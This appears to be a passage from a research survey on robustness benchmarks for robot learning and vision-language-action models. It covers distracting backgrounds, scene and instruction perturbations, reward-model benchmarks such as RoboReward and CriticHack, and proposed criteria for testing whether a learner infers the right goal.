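Even the best method lost more than half its return on the easy benchmark. Stone and colleagues also trained agents with the camera facing away from the scene, as a baseline for interpreting low scores. On the medium dynamic benchmark, agents that could see the scene barely outperformed these blind agents, so a return of about 100 shows that an agent has learned almost nothing from the images.

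Together, the distractions reduced returns more than expected from their separate effects. In the easy dynamic setting, QT-Opt with RAD kept 80% of its return with camera movement alone, 97% with colour changes alone and 87% with video backgrounds alone. If the effects were independent, it would have kept 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 = 68% with all three, but it kept 42%. At medium difficulty, it kept 13% rather than the predicted 39%. The combined result was below the prediction in all 16 comparisons, so testing distractions one at a time makes a method look more robust than it is.

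Training on video backgrounds greatly improved performance with such backgrounds, but training on colour changes made little difference. Training on more videos improved performance on unseen videos only up to a point.

### Progress since 2021

Freed and colleagues report an average return of 701 on the easy dynamic benchmark with their bisimulation method. The original study's best scores were 343 with distractions and 836 without, so the new result closes about 73% of the gap. A method called CoRe closed about half of the gap almost immediately, reaching 586 in 2021. Progress on ordinary control tasks has not carried over automatically. DreamerV3, a strong general-purpose agent that learns by reconstructing images, scored only 277.

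The remaining gap is probably larger than these figures show, because newer agents also do better without distractions. DreamerV3 scored 885 on the clean cheetah task in *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026), while the best agent in 2021 scored 546. Freed and colleagues' method scored 489 on the same task with distractions.

Freed and colleagues' largest gain was on a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target. Their method scored 930, compared with 598 for the best earlier method. They suspect that many representations emphasize what the agent's actions affect and so leave out much about the target, which the agent can't move. A representation trained to predict actions could leave out much about a tray for the same reason.

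Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the benchmark has the same name. Islam and Huber used only background distractions, drew a new random frame at every step, and replaced some of the tasks. DreamerV3 scored lower in their version than in Freed and colleagues' version on the cart and pole (125 versus 339), but higher on walking (738 versus 547). Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. TaskSense averaged 490 with distractions, but its return was 972 for standing still and 140 for the cart and pole, where it had reached 865 without distractions.

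An agent can earn a good return even if its representation still encodes the distractor. In another test, Freed and colleagues put a robot arm in front of 88 indoor scenes. Their method and DreamerV3 did about equally well at lifting a cube. The researchers then found the images with the most similar representations to each image. With DreamerV3, 40.9% of these showed the same background scene, compared with 8.0% for their method and about 1% expected by chance. A reward model that used a representation that groups images largely by background, as DreamerV3's did, could easily rely on the background if the preferences happened to correlate with it.

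### Distracting Meta-World

Distracting Meta-World puts similar moving videos behind simulated tabletop tasks. The learner trains on recordings of an expert and is scored on how often its policy succeeds. On the four tasks that Klepach and colleagues used, the videos hurt performance much more on some than on others. LAPO's success relative to a policy that copied the true actions fell from 0.98 to 0.75 at hammering, but from 0.74 to 0.18 at picking objects from a bin.

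Fechner and colleagues tested LAPO on ten tasks, using 90 videos as distractors. LAPO's average score fell from 0.85 without distractors to 0.64 with them, while the score of a method with access to action labels rose from 0.73 to 0.78. The distractors therefore mainly make it harder to infer actions from unlabelled footage.

### Robot suites that change scenes and instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Researchers usually test them on the simulated tasks in LIBERO, where many succeed more than 90% of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions, so a robot can succeed by repeating a memorized movement.

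*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates of three of the models.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
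| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Among the layout changes, adding irrelevant objects hardly affected five of the ten models, but moving the target object hurt performance much more. The models had apparently learned where the target usually was.

Most models also seemed fairly robust to reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues found a worrying reason for this. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks, so it could evidently work out the task from the scene alone. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

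Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup although the instruction still asked for the dressing. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty spot. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the target had moved more than 0.2 units, and the robot's hand tended to go to the target's old position.

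Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs and measured

Δ = p(A and B | success) − p(A | success) · p(B | success)

The probabilities describe which changes were present in the successful attempts, if all four combinations of A and B are equally common. Let s_0 be the success rate with neither change, s_A and s_B the rates with one, s_AB the rate with both, and T the sum of all four. The formula simplifies to Δ = (s_AB·s_0 − s_A·s_B)/T². It is negative exactly when s_AB/s_0 is less than (s_A/s_0)(s_B/s_0), the comparison Stone and colleagues made. Δ was consistently negative for OpenVLA-OFT, so on these robot tasks, too, changes did more harm together than expected from their separate effects.

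*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, applies 22 changes, including delayed commands and faulty position sensors, at three strengths. Seven models succeeded in 79% to 97% of unchanged episodes but 40% to 63% of changed ones. On average, models kept 78% of their original success rate when extra objects were added, the least harmful change, and 33% when part of the image was covered, the most harmful.

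Adding a distracting instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.4% of its original value, so the model does not simply ignore language. Text can disrupt its behaviour even when it fails to follow that text.

Scores on these suites have risen. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied scenes, which raised its overall LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a model that had no such additional training and scored 96.8% on the original LIBERO. A method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scores 69.7% when camera viewpoints change and 66.0% when starting poses change, but 93.3% when backgrounds change.

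### Benchmarks of reward models for robot video

Newer benchmarks test the reward itself. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of robots with instructions. The models rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and their average error ranged from 0.67 points for the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model to 1.61 for the worst.

The benchmark contains no planted distractors. Most of its source videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions that the robot had not followed. The second method keeps a model from scoring a video highly just because the robot looks competent. Training a smaller model without these two kinds of failure raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests for a related weakness, in which rephrasing an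 instruction changes the reward for the same behaviour.

Lee and colleagues also used the ratings to train a real robot on two tasks. Success rose from 5% to 50% on one and from 10% to 80% on the other. When a person judged each attempt instead, the success rates were 75% and 90%. In simulation, more accurate reward models generally produced better policies (correlation 0.83).

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that a reward model can be accurate on average and still teach a policy to pursue the wrong object. In their main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer while an upper drawer is already partly open. In a wrong-drawer failure, the robot opens the upper drawer further and does not complete the task. They trained the same initial policy on several rewards and used the simulator's state to classify the results.

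| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failure | Wrong-drawer failures as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 45% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 48% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | 53% |
| True reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 34% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 34% |

Robometer, another pretrained reward model, made the policy better at opening drawers but no better at choosing the right one. The usual checks would have missed this, because success rose during training and a random success scored higher than a random failure 85.0% of the time. It scored higher than a random wrong-drawer failure only 53.9% of the time, but wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

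Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalizes departures from the initial policy. The best policy multiplies the initial probability of each execution by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the execution's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all executions. If every execution received the average reward for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17.2% to about 30% of executions and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 23%, while other failures, which received less reward, would become less common. Training can therefore make the wrong behaviour more common even if the reward is slightly higher for the right behaviour.

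A benchmark that tests only one layout can miss goal misidentification. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube, with a similar cube as a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to stacking from one of the two starting positions. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% when the decoy started in that position, but eliminated the error when the target started there.

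The drawer result also held on a physical robot, where the Robometer policies had wrong-drawer failures in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the policies trained on the true reward.

Luo and colleagues' remedy is a form of masking. After each execution, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, renders the images again and scores the new images with Robometer. This removed the increase in both tasks, but it would also hide side effects, such as a robot that opens the right drawer and leaves another one open.

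### Noise, unfamiliar scenes and misleading cues

What a benchmark tests depends on how its distractors behave during training. The lab with the cup and the blue or grey screen could be set up in three ways:

| During training, the screen | At test, the screen | A good score shows that the learner |
|---|---|---|
| changes colour at random | changes colour at random | can filter out noise |
| is always grey | is blue | can handle an unfamiliar scene |
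| is blue for every success and grey for every failure | has a colour unrelated to success | did not mistake the screen for the goal |

The Distracting Control Suite mostly tests whether an agent can filter out noise. Its videos, colours and camera movements are chosen independently of what the agent does, so training includes successes and failures in front of every kind of background. The lab's recordings lack this evidence. A weak learner may need a lot of data to use it, but nothing in the data favours the wrong goal.

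Distracting Meta-World has the same limitation. Klepach and colleagues describe such background videos as correlated with the robot's actions, but the videos play independently of what the robot does. Fechner and colleagues make this independence explicit in their formal model, which divides the world into a part that responds to actions and a part that evolves by itself.

More realistic distractors don't necessarily fix this. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving objects that look like the target, at nine levels of difficulty. These objects make the target harder to find, but they still move independently of it.

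The LIBERO suites mainly test unfamiliar scenes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) treats camera viewpoint, background and lighting as spurious cues for successful actions, and tests its method on LIBERO-Plus. But a viewpoint that never changes during training can't be correlated with success in the training data. A policy that fails from a new viewpoint may be unable to locate the target object.

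The tests that change the requested object come closer to testing a misleading cue. The scene and the instruction pointed to the same object in training but disagreed at test. The robot kept pursuing the original object, which suggests that it had learned to act on the scene. Removing the salad dressing is less informative because it leaves no correct action. Swapping the dressing and the soup would be a better test, since a robot would succeed if it followed the instruction and fail if it went to the usual position.

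### What a test of goal inference needs

The benchmarks for policies share a further limitation. They supply either the true reward or an expert's actions, so the learner never has to infer a reward. A valid test of goal inference would meet four requirements:

1. **A cue accompanies the goal in training and separates from it at test.** The robot should be able to pursue the cue, as it could with a screen that it can switch to blue. A comparison model should train on the same amount of data with the cue varying independently, to show how much of a failure comes from the correlation.
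2. **The learner infers the reward from human data.** Simulated preferences are useful for development, but they omit people's mistakes and unstated wishes.
3. **A policy optimizes the inferred reward where the cue and the goal have separated.** Ranking recorded videos isn't enough, as the spinning arm in the Reacher task showed.
4. **The results distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence.** The test should count how often the policy reaches the cue, and a second policy trained on the true reward should show that the task is feasible.

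The existing benchmarks meet these requirements only in part.

| Benchmark | Cue tied to the goal, then separated | Reward from human data | Policy optimizes that reward | Wrong goal distinguished from incompetence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting Control Suite | no | no | no | no |
| Distracting Meta-World | no | no | no | no |
| LIBERO-Plus | when the requested object changes | no | no | partly |
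| LIBERO-PRO | when objects move | no | no | partly |
| LIBERO-MOR | no | no | no | no |
| RoboReward | no | partly | on two tasks | no |
| CriticHack | separated, but training link unknown | partly | yes | yes |

RoboReward's training labels are only partly human because they combine people's progress scores with labels that language models generated. CriticHack has the same limitation when it uses RoboReward-8B. In CriticHack's experiment, Robometer gave higher scores for opening the middle drawer when the instruction named the upper one, so it failed to match the instruction to the correct drawer. Because CriticHack doesn't control its reward models' training data, it can't show which correlation in that data caused the error.

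Among the older tests, MAGICAL separates cues from the goal but doesn't train a new policy in the changed setting. Tien and colleagues optimize a learned reward and include a true-reward control, but they use simulated preferences and don't plant a cue.

CriticHack's stacking task could meet all four requirements with fairly small changes. Researchers could collect people's preferences between videos in which the target cube always starts on the left, train a reward model on those preferences, and train a new policy with the cubes swapped. A second reward model, trained on the same number of preferences but with the cubes in random positions, would show how much the correlation between target and position mattered. Repeating the experiment with masks, slots or augmented images would measure how much each method helps with the same misleading cue.
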